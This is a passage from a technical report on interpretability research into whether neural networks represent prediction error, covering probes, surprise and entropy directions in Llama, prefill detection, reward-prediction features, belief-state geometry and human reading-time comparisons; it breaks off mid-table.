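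Yeung and colleagues steered images with ReSAE by adding the decoded difference between two whole codes. Among eight methods at their default sparsity, ReSAE produced the largest shift towards the new prompt, though most differences were within the margin of error. Adding the plain difference in activations, without a dictionary, worked nearly as well. At the larger of two levels of image distortion, it improved a measure of fit to the prompt by 0.32, compared with 0.34 for ReSAE. Because the ReSAE intervention combines all the features that differ, it doesn't show what any one of them does.

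A more precise test would remove a single feature's contribution only at the transition where the feature peaks. If the corresponding content stayed absent afterwards, that transition would be where it entered the image. If the content reappeared at the next step, the network would be recomputing it from the prompt or the rest of the image, and the feature's onset would reflect the regressions more than how the model builds an image.

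## Probing and steering: whether language models represent their own surprise

The remainder from an outside regression doesn't show whether the network computes an error of its own. To find out, researchers usually start with a probe and then try steering.

### What a successful probe can prove

A probe is a trained model, so it may compute something that the network hasn't. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes for part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 labels. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control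 task.

The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at tagging, but the large one can memorize almost anything, so its 97.3% says the least about ELMo.

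*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity on the grounds that the control task is unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control. Selectivity also conflicted with other tests in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where one probing method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the other tests indicated the opposite. The measure is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

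Another approach is to ask what an activation adds to something simpler. Researchers often train one probe on the activation and another on a baseline B, such as the word without its context, and subtract the scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this penalizes the activation for lacking what the baseline already supplies. They give the probe both inputs instead:

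conditional performance = Perf([B; x_t]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where the zeros fill the place of the missing activation. Suppose that a baseline explains 40% of the variance of some quantity, the activation explains 35%, and the two together explain 60%. Plain subtraction gives −5 points, as if the activation were useless. Conditional probing gives +20.

ELMo's two contextual layers had 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about coarse parts of speech when measured by plain subtraction, but 0.22 and 0.20 bits when measured by conditional probing. Half of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the word itself already supplied.

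### Why surprise is hard to probe for

An activation contains several things that are related to surprisal, including the token's identity and position. Rare tokens tend to be surprising. If "the" makes up one token in 20 and "chervil" one in ten million, a probe can recognize the token and output the negative log of its frequency, 3.0 nats for "the" and 16.1 for "chervil". These numbers would correlate with surprisal even though they ignore the context. Surprisal also tends to fall as the context grows, so a probe can use position alone to predict some of it.

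Random labels test whether a probe can memorize, so they don't rule out a probe that succeeds using only a rough estimate of how common each token is. Conditional probing with the token and its position as the baseline would help, as would shuffling labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles within groups to test probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success is more common at early positions, so the control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. A similar control for surprisal would shuffle its values among occurrences of the same token.

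A harder problem is that the probe may compute the prediction error itself. Suppose an activation contains an expected value of 2 and an actual value of 5. A linear probe with weights −1 and 1 outputs 3, the prediction error, even if the network never subtracts one value from the other. The same problem arises with probes on networks trained for denoising.

A linear probe is less likely to compute surprisal by itself than a plain difference. Surprisal depends on the probability of the particular token that arrived, so computing it requires multiplying information about the token by information about the expectation. For example, suppose the expected topic and the topic that arrives are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The two match when their product is +1, and no weighted sum of the two numbers correlates with a match. If a linear probe can read surprisal after controls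 for token and position, the network has therefore probably done some of the comparison. A probe with a hidden layer could do the multiplication itself.

To represent surprise, the network also needs to bring the token and the expectation about it to the same position. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) explains that the activation at a position starts as the embedding of the current token, and training then shapes it to predict the next one. The expectation about token t therefore forms at position t−1, and attention has to carry it to position t. Attention at any layer can read only what earlier positions had computed by that layer. In an 80-layer model, the final probability of token t comes out of the last layer at position t−1, so layer 21 at position t cannot read it. At most, layer 21 can compare the token with a rougher expectation from the layers below.

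### A model reading its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey began studying surprise after a finding about entropy. They had five chat models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 20 questions, and then had every model read all the answers. Each model's predictions had the lowest entropy when it read its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had no chat training, did not show lower entropy on the chat version's answers.

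The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, has public checkpoints from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect was present only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After preference training, it was also present in the user's turn and in text without any chat format.

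A simple explanation is that a model's own tokens are unsurprising to it, and that unsurprising tokens make its next predictions more confident. This would require the network to keep some record of how surprising the last token was.

### Ordered curves

The ordered curves for surprise and entropy mentioned earlier come from a search for a record of surprise in Llama-3.1-70B. Asvin G. and Lindsey divided the model's layer 21 activations into 20 or 40 groups and averaged each group. They found ordered curves for six other quantities, including the previous token's surprisal and excess surprise, which is a token's surprisal minus the entropy of the prediction for that token.

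A curve of group-averaged activations against surprisal can look clean even if surprisal accounts for little of the variance in single activations. Suppose it accounts for 1%. Averaging 1,000 activations per group divides the remaining 99% by 1,000, so surprisal then accounts for about 91% of the variance among the averages. Sorting by token frequency or position would probably also produce a clean curve.

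The curves came from the base model on web text, the chat model on the same text, and the chat model on its own replies. On web text, the two models' curves pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. The similarities between the base model's curves on web text and the chat model's curves on its own replies were −0.06 to −0.38 at layer 21 and stayed near zero across the network. The curves kept much of their shape, with a CKA of at least 0.79 for six quantities at layer 21, although the paper's main text gives a range of only 0.2 to 0.5.

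These comparisons change the model, the text and the format at once. As a control, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the chat model and format fixed and replaced the model's replies with those of a small Qwen model. The curves for the chat model's own replies and for the replacements were still nearly orthogonal. They conclude that the directions in which Llama represents surprise and entropy depend on whether it wrote the text.

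The way they compare the curves could make the cosines cancel to zero even if both curves lie on the same line. They centre the averages and then match groups that have the same value in nats, but a model's own text has much lower values than other text. Suppose both curves lie on one line, with each group placed at its entropy. The groups for the model's own text are at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 nats, with a mean of 0.4, and those for web text run from 0 to 4, with a mean of 2. If each curve is centred on its own mean, the groups at 0 nats move to −0.4 and −2, which point the same way and have a cosine of 1. The groups at 0.8 nats move to +0.4 and −1.2, which have a cosine of −1. Over the whole range of matched groups, the positive and negative cosines cancel to zero.

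This would also explain why the cosines were positive when both models processed the same web text, since the values then cover about the same range. Measuring the angles between the subspaces that the two curves span would avoid the problem. Until someone does that, the evidence for separate directions is weaker than the evidence that the curves exist.

### From one surprising token to the next prediction

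To measure what surprise does to later predictions, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed text, appended a single token, and compared the entropy of the prediction before (H) and after (H′). They tried tokens from 20 ranks of the model's own distribution, from the most likely to much less likely ones. If S is the surprisal of the appended token, the results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β.

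The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise. It averages zero when a model samples its own tokens, because the expected surprisal equals the entropy. The slope a was similar in all settings. The intercept β was near zero on web text for both the base and the chat model, but strongly negative for chat prompts.

Suppose H is 1.5 nats and the coefficients, invented for illustration, are a = 0.2, β = 0 on web text, and β = −0.4 in chat.

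| Probability of the appended token | Surprisal | New entropy, web text | New entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.22 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.80 | 1.20 |

A token that is exactly as surprising as expected leaves the entropy unchanged on web text but lowers it by 40% in chat.

Entropy can't keep dropping at that rate for long, since ten such steps would leave less than 1% of the original. All the chat measurements come from the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. The negative intercept may therefore be specific to the start of a reply, where the first word removes much of the uncertainty about what follows, rather than a feature of chat in general. Measurements in the middle of replies would distinguish between these explanations.

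The slope has a different weakness, which is that the appended tokens differ in more than surprisal. In one example they included "were", "lived" and "built", which lead to different sentences, and a more unusual word may leave more ways to continue. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the word itself.

### Steering surprise and entropy

Steering helps here because it leaves the text as it is. Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed the activations towards one group average at a time, first along the surprise curve and then along the curve for the entropy of the coming prediction on the model's own text:

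| | Surprise curve | Entropy curve |
|---|---|---|
| Layers changed | 0 to 39 | 4 to 20 |
| Size of the push, relative to the group's distance from the mean | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Effect on output entropy | roughly as large as the range of surprise covered | 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text, over a range of 0.93 |

Steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. The decrease is better evidence because almost any large disturbance might raise entropy, but a random one would be unlikely to lower it.

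Entropy is easy to read from the activations, but moving the activations along the entropy curve had only 1% to 4% of the effect expected if the output depended on it. However, the two experiments used different layers. The network might use its representation of entropy only after layer 20, where the entropy experiment made no changes. Running both experiments at the same layers would make the contrast between them much more convincing.

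The surprise curve may also not represent surprise. At the lowest layers, the network has hardly begun to form a prediction, so groups sorted by surprisal must differ there mainly in which tokens they contain. Low-surprise groups probably contain many endings of words that the tokenizer has split, and high-surprise groups many rare nouns. Pushing an activation towards "ending of a word" could change the next prediction even if the network never compares what it predicted with the token that appeared. To rule this out, one could build the curve from occurrences of a single token, such as "the", sorted by surprisal, and steer with that curve.

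If the effect survives such a test, it will be good evidence that the network encodes prediction error in a limited sense. The signal would represent the size of the surprise, but not what the network had predicted instead. Surprisal, which psycholinguists use to predict reading times, is limited in the same way.

### Noticing inserted text

A model might use the same signal to notice words that someone else has put into its reply, as when a developer "prefills" the reply by writing its beginning and letting the model continue. Llama tends to settle on a topic before it starts to answer. Asked 50 times to think of a food, it chose from far fewer foods than the base model did. When its reply was prefilled with "Haggis is", the rest had higher entropy after the prompt "Think of a food" than after "Describe haggis". The same was true in all eight subject areas tested, while the base model showed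 the reverse.

Asvin G. and Lindsey then told Llama that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asked it to judge whether its answer had been prefilled. To find out what this judgment depends on, they changed the keys and values that the attention layers had stored for the user's question. After a prefilled answer about haggis, for instance, they replaced the stored entries for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". In the five areas where Llama reliably detected short prefills, this lowered its probability of reporting one from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. In all eight areas, making the reverse change at one or more of the times tested led Llama to report prefills that had not happened.

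The replacement still worked when made after the answer was complete. By then Llama had already processed every word of the answer, so the change couldn't have affected how surprising any of them had been. The model seems to compare its answer with the question only when it has to give a verdict.

They also split the effect of the replacement into the part inside the span of all their surprise and entropy curves and the part outside it. The inside part alone didn't change the verdict, and the outside part alone had the full effect. The second result is less impressive than the first, because sixteen curves of at most 40 points each can span no more than 640 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Together, the results show that the model carries the information about the question outside those directions. Surprise could still contribute to the verdict when nobody alters the stored question.

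The companion study *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) also separates surprise from judgements of authorship, by asking Llama whether it had written various texts. Llama claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, but almost never claimed famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it predicts with very low entropy. Low surprise is therefore not enough for Llama to claim a text. Entropy did matter when Llama had written the text while playing a character. Across 22 characters, the more the ordinary assistant's entropy on a text exceeded the character's, the less often the assistant claimed it (correlation −0.81).

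The work on curves and steering used only Llama-3.1-70B, with short and simple prompts. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the effects would behave in an AI agent, which constantly switches between its own words and material such as files and search results. They also don't know how a representation of surprise changes the next prediction.

### Errors in expected reward

Another group of studies looks for errors about how well things are going. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the standard measure is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

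δ = r + γ·(value of the best next action) − (previous estimate),

where r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later ones. Suppose a player expects going left to be worth 4 points. It pays nothing at once, but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so going left was better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.5. A player who counted only immediate rewards would compute 0 − 4 = −4 and lower the estimate.

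Unlike surprisal, the TD error can be positive or negative. If the move had led to an equally unlikely room worth nothing, the surprisal would have been the same, but the error would have been −4.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a text game with two choices of left or right and a reward after the second. A learning rule based on temporal difference (TD) errors fitted Llama's choices better than one that counted only immediate rewards. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of the model's 80 layers and compared the SAE features with the rule's TD errors. The best match, at layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Zeroing this feature made Llama play worse, while zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation did not have the same effect.

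The SAE was trained without the TD errors, so nothing in its training favored learning the subtraction, which a trained probe might learn. However, picking the best of many features over 80 layers inflates the correlation. The control was also lenient, because a feature with almost no correlation may rarely be active, in which case removing it changes almost nothing. Removing an equally active feature unrelated to reward would be a fairer comparison.

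In another task, without rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points in three clusters. TD learning can also estimate which points are likely to appear soon, and the errors in those estimates correlated at 0.60 with the best-matching feature. A plain surprise signal, based on how often each step had occurred so far, reached only 0.18. Removing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy at predicting the next point from 24.3% to 18.9%.

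This task is a poor test of whether Llama tracks surprise, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.18 is only weak evidence that it tracks TD errors instead. Each point has only about four neighbours, all equally likely to come next. Once Llama is familiar with the network, every step has a surprisal of about 1.4 nats, so there is little variation for a feature to follow.

### "Dopamine neurons" in reasoning models

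The most recent of these studies, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), uses mathematics instead of games. It defines the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there, and estimates this by letting the model finish the solution several times. Ignoring a discount factor, the error for a paragraph is the value after it minus the value before it. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, the error is +0.5.

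Xu and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict these errors from the activation at the end of each paragraph, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The predictions remained about as accurate over a wide range of pruning, so a small share of the activation's coordinates was enough to predict the errors. They call these coordinates dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal errors in expected reward. In the examples they show, one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

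Neurons that track the error are hard to distinguish from neurons that track the value. The value is high after a good step and low after a bad one, so a neuron that tracked only the current value would behave much the same way. If the values before and after a paragraph were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the value after it would have a correlation of 0.71 with the error. Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, which would raise that correlation to 0.89. Neurons that predict the error well may therefore be tracking only the current value. To rule this out, one would need to show by conditional probing that they predict the error better than the current value does.

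Their practical test doesn't separate error from value either. The model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and continued with the one that the probe scored highest. All four candidates start from the same partial solution, so the value before them is the same, and ranking them by error gives the same order as ranking them by value. Choosing by the probe's score solved 72.3% of the problems on average over three models, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random. The improvement over the best alternative for each model was smaller, at 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 percentage points.

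The interventions also concern value. Xu and colleagues found a second set of coordinates that predict the value, and set the top 1% of these to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while removing random coordinates had little effect. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 barely affected factual recall. Removing them in early layers also stopped the dopamine neurons in later layers from predicting the error, but we would expect this whether the dopamine neurons encoded errors or values.

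Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates may overlap with a few that have unusually large activations. Removing those could damage the model for reasons unrelated to reward. The test on factual recall doesn't fully rule this out, because damage to each token adds up over a long solution and matters less in a short answer.

A direct test would hold the current value fixed. Suppose two partial solutions both have a 50% chance of success, but the last paragraph of each raised the first from 10% and lowered the second from 90%. A neuron that encodes value should respond equally to both, while one that encodes prediction error should respond in opposite directions.

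## Small networks trained from scratch, where the right answer can be computed

Holding one quantity fixed while varying another is hard in a large language model, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind its text. With a small network, researchers can choose the source of the training data, compute the best possible prediction at every step, and compare it with the network's activations. For example, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses a new random source with five hidden states for every sequence. The network can't memorize so many sources, and a standard procedure gives the exact probability of each hidden state after every symbol.

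Other studies use natural data and control only part of the problem.

### Learning to clean up Bach

Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, trained recurrent networks to remove noise from Bach's music. These networks update a single state h_t as each input arrives. Each token x_t consists of 12 binary values that show which notes of the octave are sounding. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each token to get an observation y_t, and trained the networks to recover x_t from the observations so far. The training loss did not involve the next token.

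Prediction can still help with this task. Suppose the earlier music makes a note 90% likely, and the noisy reading is 0.4, slightly closer to silence (0) than to sound (1). If the noise has σ = 0.4, Bayes' rule gives an 83% chance that the note is sounding. If σ is 0.15, the same reading lowers the chance to 10%, and such ambiguous readings are rare. Any past information the network uses to remove noise from the next token must already be in its state when that token arrives.

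To look for this information, Gupta and Tabas froze the trained networks and fitted a linear readout that predicts x_{t+1} from h_t. They compared it with four other predictors:

| Predictor | Input |
|---|---|
| Average frequency of each note | None |
| Logistic regression | The noisy current token, y_t |
| Logistic regression | The clean current token, x_t |
| Recurrent network trained to predict | All noisy tokens so far |

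With 64 units and σ = 0.25, the readout did better than both regressions, including the one that had the clean token. The network trained to predict did better still. The readout beat the clean-token regression only when σ was between 0.15 and 0.4.

Gupta and Tabas explain this range using the probability that a single observation is enough to identify all 12 notes. If each note sounds half the time, this probability is Φ(1/(2σ))¹², where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 99% for σ = 0.15, 76% for σ = 0.25 and 26% for σ = 0.4. The network hardly needs past observations when σ is below the range, and they argue that when σ is above it, the observations are too noisy for the network to learn the structure of the music.

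The upper limit is less convincing than the lower one because it depends on a comparison with a regression on noise-free input. At σ = 0.6 and above, the readout performed about as well as the network trained to predict, and better than the noisy-token regression at most of these levels. The denoising networks therefore seem to retain about as much predictive information as a network of this kind can extract from such noisy input.

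The clean-token regression is also a weak baseline in that it uses only one token. A network could beat it by storing the previous chord, without computing a forecast. The readout shows that the state contains predictive information, and a regression on several clean tokens would show how much of that information is memory of earlier tokens.

### Errors in the Bach networks

Gupta and Tabas then looked for prediction errors. They defined the error as

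e_t = x_t − x̂_t,

where x̂_t is the readout's prediction from h_{t−1}. The true probabilities of Bach's next chord are unknown, so this is the error of a fitted readout rather than of the best possible predictor.

In one piece of music, the squared size of the error correlated at 0.85 with the squared change in the network's state. But a large change in the music increases both. With the number of changed notes controlled for, the average partial correlation for 64-unit networks peaked at 0.29, at σ = 0.4, where the error accounts for about 8% of the remaining variation in the size of the state change.

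Even this may not reflect the error itself. The Kalman filter's state could change without any error. A rare chord is usually hard to predict, and it may also move the network's state a long way simply because it is rare. Comparing different occurrences of the same chord would control for rarity.

A second test used linear regression to decode the whole error vector from h_t. For the 64-unit network at σ = 0.25, decoding from h_t worked better in all 140 test pieces than decoding from the current and previous noisy observations, the strictest of three benchmarks. Networks of this size passed the test for σ from 0.15 to just below 0.6.

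However, the benchmark is at a disadvantage because the error contains x_t, which the network has learned to recover and the benchmark has only in noisy form. A note that sounds a quarter of the time has a variance of 0.1875, and noise with σ = 0.25 adds 0.0625, so a linear decoder that has only the noisy reading misses 25% of the note's variance. The network could outperform the benchmark just by supplying a cleaner copy of x_t. Giving the benchmark the clean tokens would remove this advantage.

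If the network still did better, its state would have to contain information about both the earlier prediction and the current token. That would be a stronger result, but the decoder, rather than the network, might be doing the subtraction (see the section on probing).

### Saving energy by cancelling the input

Other studies get prediction from a different pressure. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits that appeared in ascending order, starting again at zero after nine. Each of the 784 units received one pixel of the image. The network computed

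a_t = W·h_{t−1} + x_t and h_t = max(a_t, 0),

and training adjusted W to minimize the average absolute value of a_t, which stood in for energy use.

The network can't reduce its input x_t, so it can lower the loss only by making the internal signal W·h_{t−1} cancel it. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the internal signal is −0.7, only 0.1 remains. After training, the internal signal looked like a negative image of the expected digit, and it became sharper as the sequence went on. The match was never exact because the handwriting of the next digit couldn't be predicted.

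Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing this loss is equivalent to predicting the negative of the input, so cancellation is less of a discovery than their title suggests. In this report's terms, a_t is the remainder by construction, and the predictor is −W·h_{t−1}.

Ali and colleagues also found that some units took on distinct roles, although the loss doesn't assign any. About 17 units, which they call prediction units, kept a consistent nonzero signal late in the sequence. Silencing them stopped the network from improving its predictions over the sequence, while silencing the same number of other units had little effect. Another 552 units, which they call error units, responded differently when a wrong digit interrupted the sequence. With colour photographs instead of digits, the average network had fewer than two prediction units and about 179 error units out of 3,072, so the division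 of roles depends heavily on the data.

What the network learns also depends on which kind of energy the loss measures. When Ali and colleagues penalized only the output h_t, the networks developed broad, imprecise inhibition. A strongly negative internal signal makes the output zero whether or not the signal matches the input, so that loss does little to reward accurate prediction.

Two later studies extend the idea:

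- Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, added an energy penalty to networks of spiking neurons that classified digits. The networks came to respond differently to expected and unexpected images, and could partly reconstruct their internal representations from the expected label alone. Their classification error rose from 1.83% to 2.41%.
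- Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, used patches of images in the order in which moving eyes would see them, along with a signal for each eye movement. Minimizing a_t alone led the network to inhibit the patch that was about to appear.

In both studies, the penalty is again lower when an internal signal matches the incoming one. The Bach networks had no such penalty, so they better test whether prediction can arise without a loss that rewards it.

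### Networks with built-in error units

In PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video, the designers put in the error units themselves. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, describe how each layer compares a target A with a prediction Â and sends the difference to two groups of units:

E₊ = max(A − Â, 0) and E₋ = max(Â − A, 0).

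If the target is 5 and the prediction is 2, E₊ is 3 and E₋ is 0. If the target is 2 and the prediction is 5, E₊ is 0 and E₋ is 3. PredNet can therefore signal that something expected is missing. In the networks of Ali and colleagues, by contrast, a missing stroke makes a_t negative, so that unit outputs zero.

Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on five pairs of images, then showed it some of the first images followed by the wrong second image. The error units responded more strongly to the unexpected images, but so did every other type of unit. The increase in the units that hold the targets was about as large as in the error units, and the increase in the units that produce the predictions was smaller. A stronger response to unexpected input is therefore not enough to identify an error unit, even in a network that has them. The same doubt applies to the 552 units that Ali and colleagues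 labelled as error units because they responded this way.

Rosenbaum found that explicit errors can be large without any surprise by mapping predictive-coding errors in VGG-19, a trained image classifier. In a picture the network had correctly classified as a triceratops, the errors were largest on the animal itself. These errors approximate the gradient of the loss, which is largest where a small change in the activations would affect the loss most.

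Rosenbaum also gave the label "bald eagle" to a picture that VGG-19 had classified as a carousel with a probability of 0.9991. The errors became much larger overall, and were largest at features such as the bird's white head. In these few examples, the errors were larger overall when the label disagreed with the network's classification, and were largest in the parts of the image that mattered for the label. The "beliefs" that the same algorithm computed looked much like the ordinary activations.

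### Beliefs instead of errors

N'dri, Gebhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks*, distinguish networks that encode prediction errors from networks that predict the future without encoding errors. The first kind can encode errors in separate neurons, in the voltage of individual neurons, or only implicitly. Research on belief states suggests that transformers might be the second kind. On this account, an activation represents a probability distribution over the hidden states of the source. The network updates this distribution by Bayes' rule with each new token and needs no separate error signal.

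The cooking and botany example from the theory section can show how this works. The topic again switches with a probability of 0.02 after each token, but now the reader sees only the words "chop" and "grow". Texts about cooking produce "chop" 80% of the time, and texts about botany produce "grow" 80% of the time. Let b be the probability that the topic is cooking, given the words so far. If the next word is "grow", the new belief is

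b′ = [b·0.2·0.98 + (1 − b)·0.8·0.02] / [b·0.2 + (1 − b)·0.8].

The denominator is the probability of "grow". The numerator adds the probabilities of the two ways the word can appear and the topic can be cooking afterward. For b = 0.5, this gives 0.106/0.5 = 0.21.

To compute the prediction error, count "chop" as 1 and "grow" as 0, and subtract the probability of "chop". The best forecast of the new belief, made before the word arrives, is 0.98·b + 0.02·(1 − b). Here is the same word in two contexts:

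| | At the start | After four "chop"s |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in cooking before "grow" | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Prediction error for the word | −0.50 | −0.78 |
| Forecast of the new belief | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| New belief | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| New belief minus forecast | −0.29 | −0.08 |

"Grow" is more surprising after four occurrences of "chop", but it moves the belief only about a quarter as far from its forecast, because the reader is already confident about the topic. If a network stored only b, an outside predictor of its activations would therefore leave a smaller remainder where "grow" is more surprising.

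### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) trained small transformers on sources like this one. For a source with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the 64-dimensional activations reproduced that fractal, even when fitted on only 20% of the inputs. When the map was fitted to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

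In that source, the next-token probabilities contain the same information as the belief, so the network might represent only the probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Fitting the map to beliefs favours the match with the true beliefs, but the map couldn't have separated beliefs that the activations didn't distinguish. The map worked only with the activations of all layers joined together.

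These results show that beliefs are present, not how the network updates them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined the update in transformers with one layer. Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, whereas attention handles all earlier tokens at once. They found that attention approximates the belief with a sum:

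prior + Σ (belief given one token alone − prior).

In the cooking example, each "chop" contributes +0.288, fading by 4% per step, and "grow" contributes −0.288. After four "chop"s and a "grow", the sum is 1.25, which is impossible for a probability, and the correct belief is 0.87. In the trained networks, the MLP layer adjusts such sums towards the correct beliefs.

A token's contribution to this sum is the same whether or not the earlier tokens made it likely, so the attention step doesn't compute a prediction error. The MLP step could compute one because it has access to the combined result, but Piotrowski and colleagues have not fully worked out what that step does. Their account of attention implies that a source whose influence alternates in sign needs two attention heads, because attention weights can't be negative. Consistent with this, networks with one head did worse on such sources,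 and adding a second head fixed the problem.

Researchers have since found belief states in more realistic settings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports them in transformers trained on ordinary-looking text. Another language model wrote this text while the researchers steered it through a hidden sequence of states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

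Some of the probes' accuracy comes from simpler information, since they often scored surprisingly well even on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. But replacing the belief at the last ten positions moved the model's prediction towards the one the new belief implied, and inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Balcells and colleagues caution that the replacement may have worked through the next-token probabilities, which are part of the belief.

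### Telling the two accounts apart

Finding beliefs does not rule out an error signal, since a network could use errors to update its beliefs. Aitchison and Lengyel (2017), in *With or without you*, describe this combination as Bayesian predictive coding. Decoding an error does not prove that the network stores one, since a flexible probe could compute it from the network's current belief and the last word. In the cooking example, a belief of 0.87 just after "grow" can only have come from a belief of 0.97, so the error must have been −0.78.

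A better test needs two histories that end with the same token and the same belief but differ in how surprising the last token was. Such pairs don't occur in the two-topic source, but they do in a simple source that Shai and colleagues use as an illustration. It repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, starting at a point in the cycle that the reader doesn't know.

- After 1, 1, the second 1 must have been the random bit, so the next token is certain to be 0.
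- After 1, 0, either of the two could have been the random bit, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

If the third token is 0 in both cases, the reader knows that it was the fixed 0 and that a 1 comes next. The two histories have the same length, last token, belief and future, but the last token had a surprisal of zero in the first history and 0.69 nats in the second.

A network that encoded only beliefs should have the same activation after both histories, apart from any memory of the middle token, while one that also encoded prediction error should have different activations. Researchers could measure the effect of memory by comparing later points in the sequence, where the reader already knows the position in the cycle and only the random bit differs. If the activations after the first two histories differ by more than this effect, that would be evidence of an error signal,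 and steering along the difference would show whether the network uses the signal.

An ideal predictor of a known source doesn't need such a signal, because both histories have the same future. A language model, however, has to infer what kind of text it is processing, and a surprising word may indicate that the text is erratic and that more surprises will follow. The surprise directions in Llama could be part of this inference, which would also explain why steering towards high surprise made its next predictions less certain.

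## Comparison with human reading times and brain recordings

Researchers need outside evidence that a remainder reflects more than their choice of predictor, and human reading times can provide some. People slow down at words with high surprisal. If a remainder also predicted differences in reading time among equally surprising words, it would probably reflect something real about the text or how people process it.

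### Extending a straight line through the activations

Barenholtz calls the straight-line measure from the introduction "trajectory extrapolation error". Suppose the activations at three successive words are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The best-fitting line, continued one step, reaches (4, 0). If the next activation is (4, 3), the error is 3. For three words, the prediction is always

x̂_t = (4·x_{t−1} + x_{t−2} − 2·x_{t−3}) / 3.

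The weights don't depend on x_t, so this is a real forecast, though a crude one. On the theory section's series with coefficient 0.9, it would explain 67% of the variance, compared with 80% for copying the last value.

Barenholtz tested the measure on self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each new word. The baseline model used the word's length, frequency and position, and the reading time of the previous word. Barenholtz then added surprisal from GPT-2 small, and then extrapolation error.

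One data set came from more than 2,000 people reading 24 garden-path items, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". The analysis covered the word that reveals the correct parse and the two words after it. Surprisal did not improve on the baseline. Extrapolation error did, but by an amount that depended on the settings:

| Layer (of 12) | Words in the fit | Improvement in AIC |
|---|---|---|
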